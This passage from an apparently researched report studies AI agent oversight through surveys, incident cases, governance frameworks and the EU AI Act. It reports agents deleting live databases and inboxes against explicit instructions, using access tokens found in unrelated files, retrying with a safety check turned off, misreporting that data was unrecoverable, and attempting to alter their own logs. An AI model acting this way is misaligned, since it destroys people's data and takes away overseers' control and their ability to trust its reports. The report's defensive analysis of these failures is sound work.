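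Between April and July 2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI. Each rated one imagined use of an agent in each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional work. People who trusted the agent more, or had already used AI for the task, wanted to delegate more of it, while those who worried that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Once the researchers accounted for such factors, concern about privacy made no clear difference.

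Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described how the agent should do the task. They explicitly kept a right to review, approve or make the final decision in only 8.8% of their answers, and asked for sources, reasons or confirmation in 3.3%. Wheeler and colleagues interpret the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", but this interpretation rests mainly on the 66.2% of answers in which people asked the agent to help or work alongside them. The 8.8% probably understates the demand for control, because the question didn't mention approval and people who wanted no automation never saw it.

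Whether people want to delegate a task also depends on how it feels to them. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American workers, who rated how pointless 171 tasks seemed, using questions drawn from David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". The more pointless a task seemed, the more they wanted to delegate it and the less human involvement they thought it needed. For the tasks that seemed pointless, they cared more that an agent was fast and simple than that it could explain itself.

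Whether workers find a task pointless is a poor guide to whether an agent needs supervision when doing it. Workers tended to find processing loan applications and reviewing legal documents pointless, but a mistake in either can seriously harm somebody else. Ghia and colleagues note that such work may matter for compliance or accountability even when it feels meaningless to the person doing it. A clerk might gladly hand over the matching of invoices to purchase orders because it feels pointless, although it is one of the company's main defences against paying false invoices.

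## What incident reports show about missing limits

Usage records can show that people approve actions without reading them, but they seldom show what happened when one of those actions went wrong. Incident reports fill part of this gap, because people who lose data to an agent sometimes publish what they asked for, what the agent did and what data they recovered. Three of the best-documented cases involve databases, and one involves an inbox.

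### SaaStr's database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for software businesses. He was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the live database, which included 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to leave things alone. But Replit kept test and live data in a single database, so an agent working on a test version could delete live records. SaaStr didn't know the database was shared. Lemkin apparently found out about the deletion afterwards. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he wondered whether the database had disappeared since his last session.

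The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered databases. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's account. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. Many reports repeat this as the cause, but it comes from the agent, which also made the false claim about recovery.

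Keeping the live database separate and out of the agent's reach would have prevented the loss. Within days, Replit announced this change and a mode in which the agent plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### The DataTalks.Club course platform, February 2026

The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes a loss that he partly watched happen. He was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists everything it manages. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from DataTalks.Club, his existing course platform, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month. The rest happened on the evening of 26 February:

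1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform started building everything again. He noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the run.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, and he didn't notice.
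4. The agent announced that it would switch to "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything in the state file, because this would be cleaner. That seemed logical to him, so he let it run.

The state file now listed the live platform. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups.

Grigorev could see the command and a sensible reason for it, but not that the agent had changed what the command would delete. A finance manager who approves a payment after an agent has edited the account number is in the same position. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for approval, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. That check would probably have prevented the deletion, since he had caught the earlier mistake by reading such a list. Deletion protection, a setting that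 blocks deletion until someone turns it off, would have saved the database even if he had not read the list.

Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours later. He now runs every destructive command himself and uses software to check each night that his backups can be restored.

### A Meta researcher's inbox, February 2026

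Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been testing OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars. After it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, she asked it to look at her real one and suggest what to archive or delete. She also told it, "don't action until I tell you to," according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

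The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses the record of a long session to fit within what the model can handle. Yue says her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she told it by instant message to stop, but it kept deleting. She had to run to her computer and shut down the processes there.

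The story relies on Yue's own posts and screenshots. She confirmed that it was a real mistake and not a test, as Ahmed (2026) also reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists an attempt to delete them. It is unclear whether she lost any for good.

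Yue could see what was going wrong, but the only control within her reach was to send the agent another message. Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the harm without interfering with the task, since she had asked only for suggestions. Afterwards, the agent told her it had saved a rule to get her explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than her original request did, but the agent could still fail to follow it.

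### PocketOS's bookings, April 2026

PocketOS supplies booking software to car rental firms. On 24 April, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with login details. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

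Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it gave access to everything in the Railway account. ICAEW, an accountancy body, writes that he was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, the interface for other programs, where deletion was immediate. Someone deleting it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

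Euronews (2026) reported that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Crane wrote that Railway had no way to limit a token. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but the website didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes mostly limit which projects a token works on, not what it can do there, so a token for managing a live site's domains might still have been able to delete that site's database. The 48-hour delay is a better candidate for the single missing limit, because it would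 have made the deletion reversible whichever token the agent found. Railway has since extended the delay to its API.

### Causes in 290 reports of misused files

Four widely publicized cases may not be typical. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government list of security flaws. Harm had definitely occurred in 158 reports. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect.

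The researchers read 100 reports to work out a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They attributed each cause to the model, the harness or the user's review.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Causes within it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
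| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147), fixed rules that didn't suit the task (130) |
| User review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

A report can have several causes, so the totals add up to far more than 290. Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports (36%), but users did not look at a harmful action and approve it in all of them. In the 80 reports with automatic approval, users had arranged for actions to run without asking them. In the 31 with uninformative prompts, the request gave the user too little information. One prompt asked for permission to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but could contain any code. Six reports had both problems.

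The scheme has no category for a user who approved an action despite a clear warning. Anthropic's trial with paid testers suggests that this is common, but the 290 reports can't confirm it.

Of the reports of harm and demonstrated attacks that included the outcome, 40% involved a permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. In 68% of the reports that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. A user who relies on an agent to report its own mistakes will therefore miss many of them.

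### Patterns in Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic has published five examples adapted from its internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In the table below, the middle column gives the company's reasons for treating each action as unauthorised, and the last column gives a limit that would probably have prevented it.

| What the agent did | Why it lacked permission | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Was asked to "clean up old branches" and deleted them from a shared server | The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer | A clearer request, or no permission to delete shared branches |
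| Hit a login error and searched settings files for other access tokens | Those tokens might have been for a different task | Tokens kept where the agent can't read them |
| Was asked to "cancel my job" and tried to delete the one with the closest name | The job could have belonged to someone else | Permission to cancel only the user's own jobs |
| Prepared to post a script on an outside website for debugging | The user might have considered it confidential | A checkpoint before anything leaves the company |
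| Failed a check before releasing software and retried with the check turned off | The release could have affected systems that others use | A check that the agent can't turn off |

Anthropic published these examples a month before the PocketOS deletion, which combined two of the patterns. The agent used a token intended for something else, and it later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The published examples don't show how common each pattern is.

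A clearer request would have helped in the cases of the branches and the job, where the user's words could be misread. It probably would not have prevented any of the four public cases, because Lemkin, Yue and Grigorev had all clearly told their agents what not to touch, and nothing in Crane's account suggests his request was ambiguous.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Written instructions work only if the model follows them, unlike limits enforced by software. Crane's project rules told the agent never to guess, and Cursor's own instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

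Zhong and colleagues found that instructions failed in two ways. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction it still had, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the session's record, as Yue's did. Better models may ignore fewer instructions, but the researchers note that they still can't follow instructions they no longer receive. Yue's weeks of testing couldn't reveal this problem because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

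Software limits often failed too. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the command line, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the file tools could open it from the command line. In 52, a filter blocked commands based on their wording. Such a filter can block the usual delete command, but an agent may still be able to delete the file by writing a short program. PocketOS lost its data through a similar gap, because Railway had protected one way of deleting data but not another.

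These failures suggest attaching the limit to whatever needs protection rather than to one of the agent's tools. In the invoice example, the bank rather than the harness could hold payments to newly changed accounts, which would cover every route the agent might use.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less involvement from the user. These are the developers' own tests. The system protects only files, so it couldn't have saved PocketOS's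 database, which was on another company's servers.

Enforced limits can also block legitimate work, and people then turn them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Limits that barely interfere with the user's work, such as a delay before deletion becomes final, are more likely to stay on.

### What incident reports leave out

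Incident reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and Cursor for 37, but this may only mean that Claude Code has more users or that its users report faults more publicly. Many people who lose a few files probably tell nobody. Yue's post, by contrast, drew almost 10 million views, partly because of her job.

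The same gap makes it hard to judge automatic approval, which features in 28% of the reports. A similar share of interactive Claude Code sessions, 25%, began with permission prompts off, but this doesn't show that turning off the prompts adds little risk. The reports cover 13 products over two years, while the 25% covers one product at a later date. A fair comparison would need the rate of harm with and without prompts, for the same product and similar work.

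The reports also cannot show how often a checkpoint prevented harm. Suppose a checkpoint stops 90 of every 100 harmful actions. Only the ten that a person approved can lead to incident reports, so someone who read only the reports would conclude that the checkpoint always fails. Limits set in advance are even less visible, because an agent that never had permission to delete a database leaves no incident to report. Much of the oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers was preventive.

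Grigorev reports that he noticed the unexpected list of new resources and stopped the agent before it created them all. People seldom write up such successes, and this one is on record only because, later that evening, he let the agent run the command that deleted his platform.

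## What governance frameworks would reserve for people and put on record

Governments and AI companies have published a good deal of advice on which actions an agent should leave to people and what it should record. The main documents on agents are voluntary, unlike laws such as the EU's AI Act.

Much of the advice repeats ideas from two earlier papers. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) proposed preventing agents from taking some actions and requiring a person's approval for others. It also proposed a ledger of the agent's actions that users could read, and a shutdown control that the agent couldn't tamper with. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues examined three ways to let others see what agents do: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs for later investigation. They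 warned that these measures could also threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever collects the information.

### Three sets of recommendations

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) came out the same month. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The third set, ten principles for managing agents, came from an international meeting on AI safety that Singapore hosted, also in May. The tenth principle concerns human oversight.

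| | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | International principle on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Need approval, e.g. editing sensitive data | Need approval, e.g. resetting a system | Need approval |
| Irreversible actions | Need approval, e.g. payments, messages and permanent deletion | Need approval, e.g. deleting critical records | Need approval |
| Atypical actions | Need approval, e.g. using a system outside the agent's job | Trigger an alert or a pause | Need approval |
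| Limits that users set | Users can add their own | Not mentioned | No separate category |
| Who decides the list | The organisation, plus any limits its users add | Designers or operators, never the agent | The company using the agent |
| If no reviewer answers | The action doesn't run | High-impact actions can't run without approval | The agent pauses, but there is no rule for how long |
| When autonomy may widen | In stages, by user group, tool and system | In steps, after continuous evaluation, with a way back | When the agent's record shows that it is reliable |

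The frameworks differ most on whether an agent should do high-stakes work at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Their approval steps are partly meant to stop such an agent from moving on to riskier work. A company that followed this advice might let the invoice agent match invoices to orders but would probably leave the payments to a clerk. IMDA would let the agent make the payments if a person approved them.

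None of the lists clearly covers the change of bank details. The edit is easy to reverse, so a rule about irreversible actions wouldn't cover it. It might count as editing sensitive data, or as atypical if the supplier has used the same account for ten years. IMDA's example of atypical behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median, which is easy to define because length can be measured. For supplier records, the company would do better to name the specific action and require approval for any change to where money goes.

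### How companies sort their actions

IMDA's framework includes case studies that show how much judgement goes into these lists. Dayos, a company that automates office software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The scores produced three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
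|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the employee who asked confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos treats every action in the first tier as reversible, but while a password reset can be reversed, some of its consequences can't. Someone who tricked the agent into resetting a colleague's password could read that colleague's email long before the next audit. The tiers also separate "access requests", which the agent handles alone, from "permission modifications", which it may not make, and the two could be hard to tell apart.

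Terminal 3, a data privacy technology supplier, has people set the terms before its payroll agent starts. Each month, the human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer. Special hardware then blocks anything outside those terms. This resembles plan approval, except that the hardware enforces the plan. The agent also receives only reference codes instead of employees' bank details, so a planted email is less likely to make it redirect a salary. A spending ceiling alone wouldn't offer this protection, because a redirected salary can be the correct amount.

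### Who decides when to ask

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the agent must not decide when it needs approval. In the case of the thief's note, for example, an agent that has been fooled sees no reason to ask. It is less clear how this advice applies to current products. In Magentic-UI, a language model decides whether some actions need approval, and in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves most actions that would once have gone to the user. On a strict reading, both delegate the decision to the AI system, though on a looser one the developer has set the policy and a separate model only applies it. The looser reading seems reasonable for routine actions. For high-impact actions, however, the agencies also say that nothing should run without prior human approval, which a classifier cannot give.

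The agencies suggest that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The extra reviewers may help less than one would expect from their number. The testers in Anthropic's trial caught few of the dangerous commands that the software had missed, and several agents built on one model could easily miss the same problems.

IMDA would have the software refuse an action if the reviewer can't be reached, or if the company has no approval policy for it. This is a sensible default for the invoice agent, because an overnight refusal costs at most a late fee or a lost discount. It is less suitable when delay could cause serious damage, such as when an agent is defending a network against an attack. The company then needs a second reviewer on call, or a limited emergency action that it has approved in advance, such as disconnecting one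 machine.

IMDA also advises that the request itself be short, make the risk clear and include useful extras such as a confidence score. For simple actions the reviewer can approve or reject, and for a plan it may be better to let them edit it. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written justification whether the reviewer approves or rejects. Most of this is sensible, but the confidence score could mislead. If the invoice agent believes the thief's note, the score will be high and will wrongly reassure the manager. A fact from the harness, such as the date the account number last changed, would be safer.

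Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, explains complex commands in plain language before it asks for approval. It can also ask again about a type of command the user has already allowed, if a new command of that type looks riskier. Similarly, a payments agent could ask a finance manager to approve a riskier payment to a supplier whose payments normally go through without a check. However, Tencent's users can approve a shell command permanently for a project, which fits poorly with IMDA's advice that an agent's permissions should generally expire with the task or session.

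### When an agent may do more alone

All three documents would let an agent earn more autonomy. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, did this in phases. In October 2025 it gave two coding assistants to its own staff, for low-risk systems only and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to developers in other agencies and plans to include contractors later. In the second phase, users can choose sandboxes where the agent asks for approval less often. IMDA's account describes tests and simulated attacks between the phases but does not mention an error rate that the assistants had to meet.

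Without such a number, "reliable" can mean whatever the company likes. But a company that pays eleven invoices a week would need more than five years to make the 3,000 or so fraud-free payments that would show a fraud rate below 0.1%. By then the agent's supplier will have replaced the model many times. IMDA lists a model update among the changes that should trigger a new review, so the company may never reach 3,000 payments on the same model. Small companies will have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as the supplier's tests, or widen the agent's autonomy only where a mistake would do little harm.

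The agent's record can also be misleading. The international principle recommends using data on the agent's performance to decide when to relax approvals. If the company measures performance by how often the manager rejects a payment, the agent will appear to improve when the manager stops reading the requests. The company would then remove the approval step based on payments that nobody had reviewed. It should instead count errors discovered in other ways, such as when a supplier reports that a payment never arrived.

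Companies that sell agents have also pressed for fewer approvals. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent security, Anthropic and Perplexity called approval fatigue a core weakness. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should require human approval. The experiments on approval mostly support the companies' position, though each company has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions.

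### What goes into the log, and who can read it

All three documents recommend that companies log what agents do, but they differ on the details. IMDA would start with high-risk activities, such as payments and changes to databases, and would make it impossible to delete the record of a failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would log much more: prompts, tool calls, reasoning, use of memory and every change in the agent's permissions. The international principles add the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The finance manager needs that last item because it would connect the new bank details to the email, but it is the hardest to record faithfully, since the model may have to supply it.

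More logging has drawbacks. The agencies concede that agents' logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract useful information. Logs can also hold passwords and customers' data, which makes them a target for theft. To handle the volume, IMDA suggests setting alerts, for example for repeated failed attempts to use a tool, and leaving low-priority ones for a scheduled review.

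To guard against tampering, the agencies also say that an agent should have no permission to write to the logs and that a person should have to approve any request to delete them. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the employee had no authority to ask.

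They also suggest flagging any difference between what an agent said it would do and what it did, but most of these flags would probably reveal little, judging by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's findings.

Who can see the logs is the least settled part. IMDA expects the company to use its logs to step in, find faults and carry out audits, and advises it to ask outside suppliers for logs of tool calls. The international principles would also give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them, much like OpenAI's ledger. Outsiders would have less access. If a thief diverted a payment and the real supplier wanted to know what happened, the supplier might at best have the name of a person to contact under IMDA's framework. The international principles say that an agent's decisions should be understandable to affected outsiders too, but they don't say that outsiders should see the log.

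### Giving each agent an identity

A log is of little use if several agents share one account, or if an agent acts under its user's name. IMDA therefore recommends that each agent have a unique, verifiable identity tied to an accountable person, department or supervising agent. The log should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves.

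The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would go further and refuse access to any agent missing from a central register. They also want agents to prove their identity again before each action that needs special permission, and to use credentials that expire. Short-lived, narrow credentials would have helped PocketOS, whose agent found an old token with access to everything.

Knowing which agent took an action does not reveal who caused it, as the agencies illustrate with a procurement agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The log looks normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The invoice agent's log would look normal too, correctly recording that the finance manager's agent paid the invoice on the manager's behalf, but it would not show who wrote the email.

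Much of NIST's published work on agents concerns identity as well. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), the institute began a programme in February on identity, security and how agents work with other systems. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also released a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, and planned sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors that could inform later guidance. On NIST's cyber security blog, Fisher (2026) argues for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) discusses how to design the systems that would provide it in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

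Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves people harmed by agents dangerously exposed. The unpaid supplier, who has no right to see the log, is in a similar position under the voluntary frameworks.

In May 2026 China's internet regulator proposed a more public form of identification, a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, its declared capabilities and whether it had passed compliance checks. Such a register could help a supplier who receives an unexpected email from an agent, if the email includes an identifier the supplier can check.

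### What users and buyers are told

IMDA separates people who deal with a company's agent, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their own work. It recommends telling customers, at the moment of contact, that they are dealing with an agent. The company should also tell them what the agent may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees need the same information, along with training in how agents typically fail and enough practice to keep their own skills.

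An alliance of Chinese AI developers has committed its members to showing users the full sequence of an agent's actions and to drawing attention to the critical ones as they happen. The second commitment matters more, because few people will read the full sequence. IMDA, by contrast, asks for general information in advance about what an agent may do, which wouldn't have alerted the finance manager to the changed account.

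A company that buys an agent depends on what the developer discloses. IMDA advises buyers to ask for details of the agent's capabilities, data handling and security, and to restrict the agent or look for another if the answers are poor. Public information often won't be enough. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 leading agents, using public sources and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four of the 30 had a safety report specific to the agent rather than the underlying model.

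Developers may have run tests they didn't publish, so the index measures openness rather than safety. It also predates the results Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 on their automated approvers. Those results are closer to what a buyer needs. A finance manager can't learn from a model's safety report how many bad payments the approver lets through, what the log contains or how to undo a change to a supplier's record.

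### Which recommendations have evidence behind them

All three documents rely heavily on other guidance, company practice and expert judgement, which is understandable in such a new field. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. For example, the international principles cite IMDA's framework and the agencies' guidance, so the three are not independent.

| Recommendation | Support offered in the documents | Other evidence |
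|---|---|---|
| Enforce limits in software, not instructions | Practical experience with agents such as OpenClaw | Strong: agents failed to follow instructions in 56 of 290 incident reports |
| Require approval for irreversible actions | Examples and existing products | Mixed: the losses are real, but reviewers miss many dangerous actions |
| Don't treat written reasoning as a full explanation | Research by Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Strong: several experiments agree |
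| Stop agents from editing logs | Argument and invented scenarios | Some: OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their records |
| Widen autonomy as the agent proves reliable | Anthropic's data on how experienced users behave | Weak: the data show what people do, not whether it is safe |
| Keep employees' skills in practice | One study of customer-support staff | Uneven |

In the last row, IMDA warns that people may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work, but the study it refers readers to doesn't support the warning. *Generative AI at Work*, a study of customer-support workers, found some evidence that AI assistance helped them learn. The software suggested replies that workers could use or ignore, so the result may not carry over to agents that do the whole job, and IMDA's warning could still be right.

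The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is a judgement too. They present it as a precaution until security practices, tests and standards mature, and say that organisations should put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They don't estimate what companies would lose by waiting. A hospital or a power company may still find the advice persuasive, because the worst outcomes there are so bad. The advice is harder to apply to a small business whose agent handles modest invoices.

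### Auditing the people who approve

IMDA also recommends checking whether human oversight works. The current version of its framework proposes tracking how often reviewers override the agent, since a low rate may mean that they approve without thinking. It also proposes tracking how quickly they respond, since quick answers may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. Finally, it suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. IMDA cites no study that tests any of these measures.

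Two imaginary companies illustrate a basic problem with the override rate. Each has an agent that proposes 10,000 payments, and neither company's manager ever refuses a good one.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments the agent proposes | 17 | 100 |
| Share the manager catches | 80% | 13.6% |
| Payments the manager refuses | About 14 | About 14 |
| Override rate | 0.14% | 0.14% |
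| Bad payments that go through | About 3 | About 86 |

The override rates are identical, although Company B pays about 25 times as many bad invoices. Wrong refusals would obscure the difference further. If both managers also refused 2% of good payments, both rates would be a little over 2%, and nearly all refusals would be mistakes. Setting a target for the override rate would be worse still, because managers could meet it by refusing payments at random.

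Response times are somewhat more promising, since people in *Looks Fine to Me* spent longer on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect. But an experienced manager can correctly approve a familiar payment in two seconds, and a long response time may only mean that the manager left the request open during lunch.

Comparing reviewers with each other can also mislead a company. If nine out of ten managers approve everything, the one who reads the requests is the outlier. The company should find out why that person's decisions differ before treating the difference as a problem.

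Planted test cases could distinguish Company A from Company B, just as fake commands could measure developers' miss rates. The harness would occasionally show the manager a fake request that the company knows is bad, such as a payment to an account that changed that morning, and record how often the manager refuses.

A company could tell such different managers apart by planting ten fakes and treating five or more refusals as a sign of attention. A manager who catches 80% of bad payments would fail this test less than 1% of the time, and one who catches 13.6% would pass it less than 1% of the time. Smaller differences take more fakes to detect. Even if a manager refuses 40 of 50 fakes, the share they would catch in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

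The result also lets the company use the override rate to estimate how many bad payments the agent proposed. If the manager refused 14 payments that turned out to be bad, and catches 80% of fakes, the agent probably proposed about 17 bad payments, of which three went through. If the manager catches only 13.6%, the agent probably proposed about 103, and the company should look for the 89 that went through.

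This works only if the fakes are about as hard to spot as real frauds. A $1 million payment to an obviously bogus supplier would make any manager look vigilant. The company could base its fakes on past frauds and near misses, and include several kinds, such as duplicate invoices and orders that don't exist. It would still learn little about frauds that nobody has thought of.

The frequency of fake payments is a problem for small companies. At eleven payments a week, ten fakes a year would make up nearly 2% of what the manager sees, more than the 1% of payments that are really bad. This may make the manager more alert, which is welcome, but the measured rate would then apply only while the tests continue.

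To limit the surveillance that worried Mitchell and colleagues, the company should decide in advance who can see an individual's results. It must also keep the fake payment proposals out of the agent's record. Otherwise the agent will appear to have made them, and the company may restrict it for no reason.

The frameworks already recommend something close to this. IMDA advises companies to check that restrictions and approval steps work by attempting forbidden actions before an agent goes into use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular tests of whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including human review. These tests show whether a request reaches a person and whether the action waits for an answer, but a checkpoint can pass them even if the person reviewing the requests approves everything.

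Planted cases could also show which requests work best. A company could add the line "new account number, changed today" to half of its fakes and compare how often each kind is caught. It would need about 40 fakes of each kind to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 60%. That is too many for one finance manager, but a supplier of agents could run the comparison across many customers that agreed to take part.

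## Rules in particular settings: hiring, medicine, payments and government

The lists of actions that agents should leave to people are voluntary, but binding law already covers some of what agents do. Most of that law applies to particular kinds of decisions, such as whom to hire, regardless of whether a person, a simple program or an agent prepares them. The EU has two of the broadest rules, one on high-risk AI systems and one on automated decisions about individuals.

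### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by their use. These include systems that select job applicants or assess who can receive public benefits. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent, even though it can lose a company a lot of money.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. The overseer must be able to do five things, which the table applies to an agent that scores job applications, rejects some candidates by email and invites others to interviews.

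| What the overseer must be able to do | Why this is hard with a hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves oddly | Each rejection can look reasonable even if the overall pattern is unfair |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A recruiter can know about the bias and still skim |
| Interpret the output correctly | A score may depend on a web page the agent read ten steps earlier |
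| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can change a score but can't unsend a rejection |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Half the candidates may already have their invitations |

The Act doesn't limit the share of errors a human overseer may miss. A recruiter could have all five abilities and still overlook most wrongful rejections. The Act's most specific requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before a deployer acts on it.

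Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell applicants when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the system is an agent, a truthful explanation may require the record of its tool calls as well as the final score.

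Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The postponement doesn't cover the duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

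The new regulation also softened a training requirement. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on its purpose. If someone in human resources tells a general office agent to rank job applicants, even in a single chat message, the company may turn the agent into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14.

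### When a person's involvement counts

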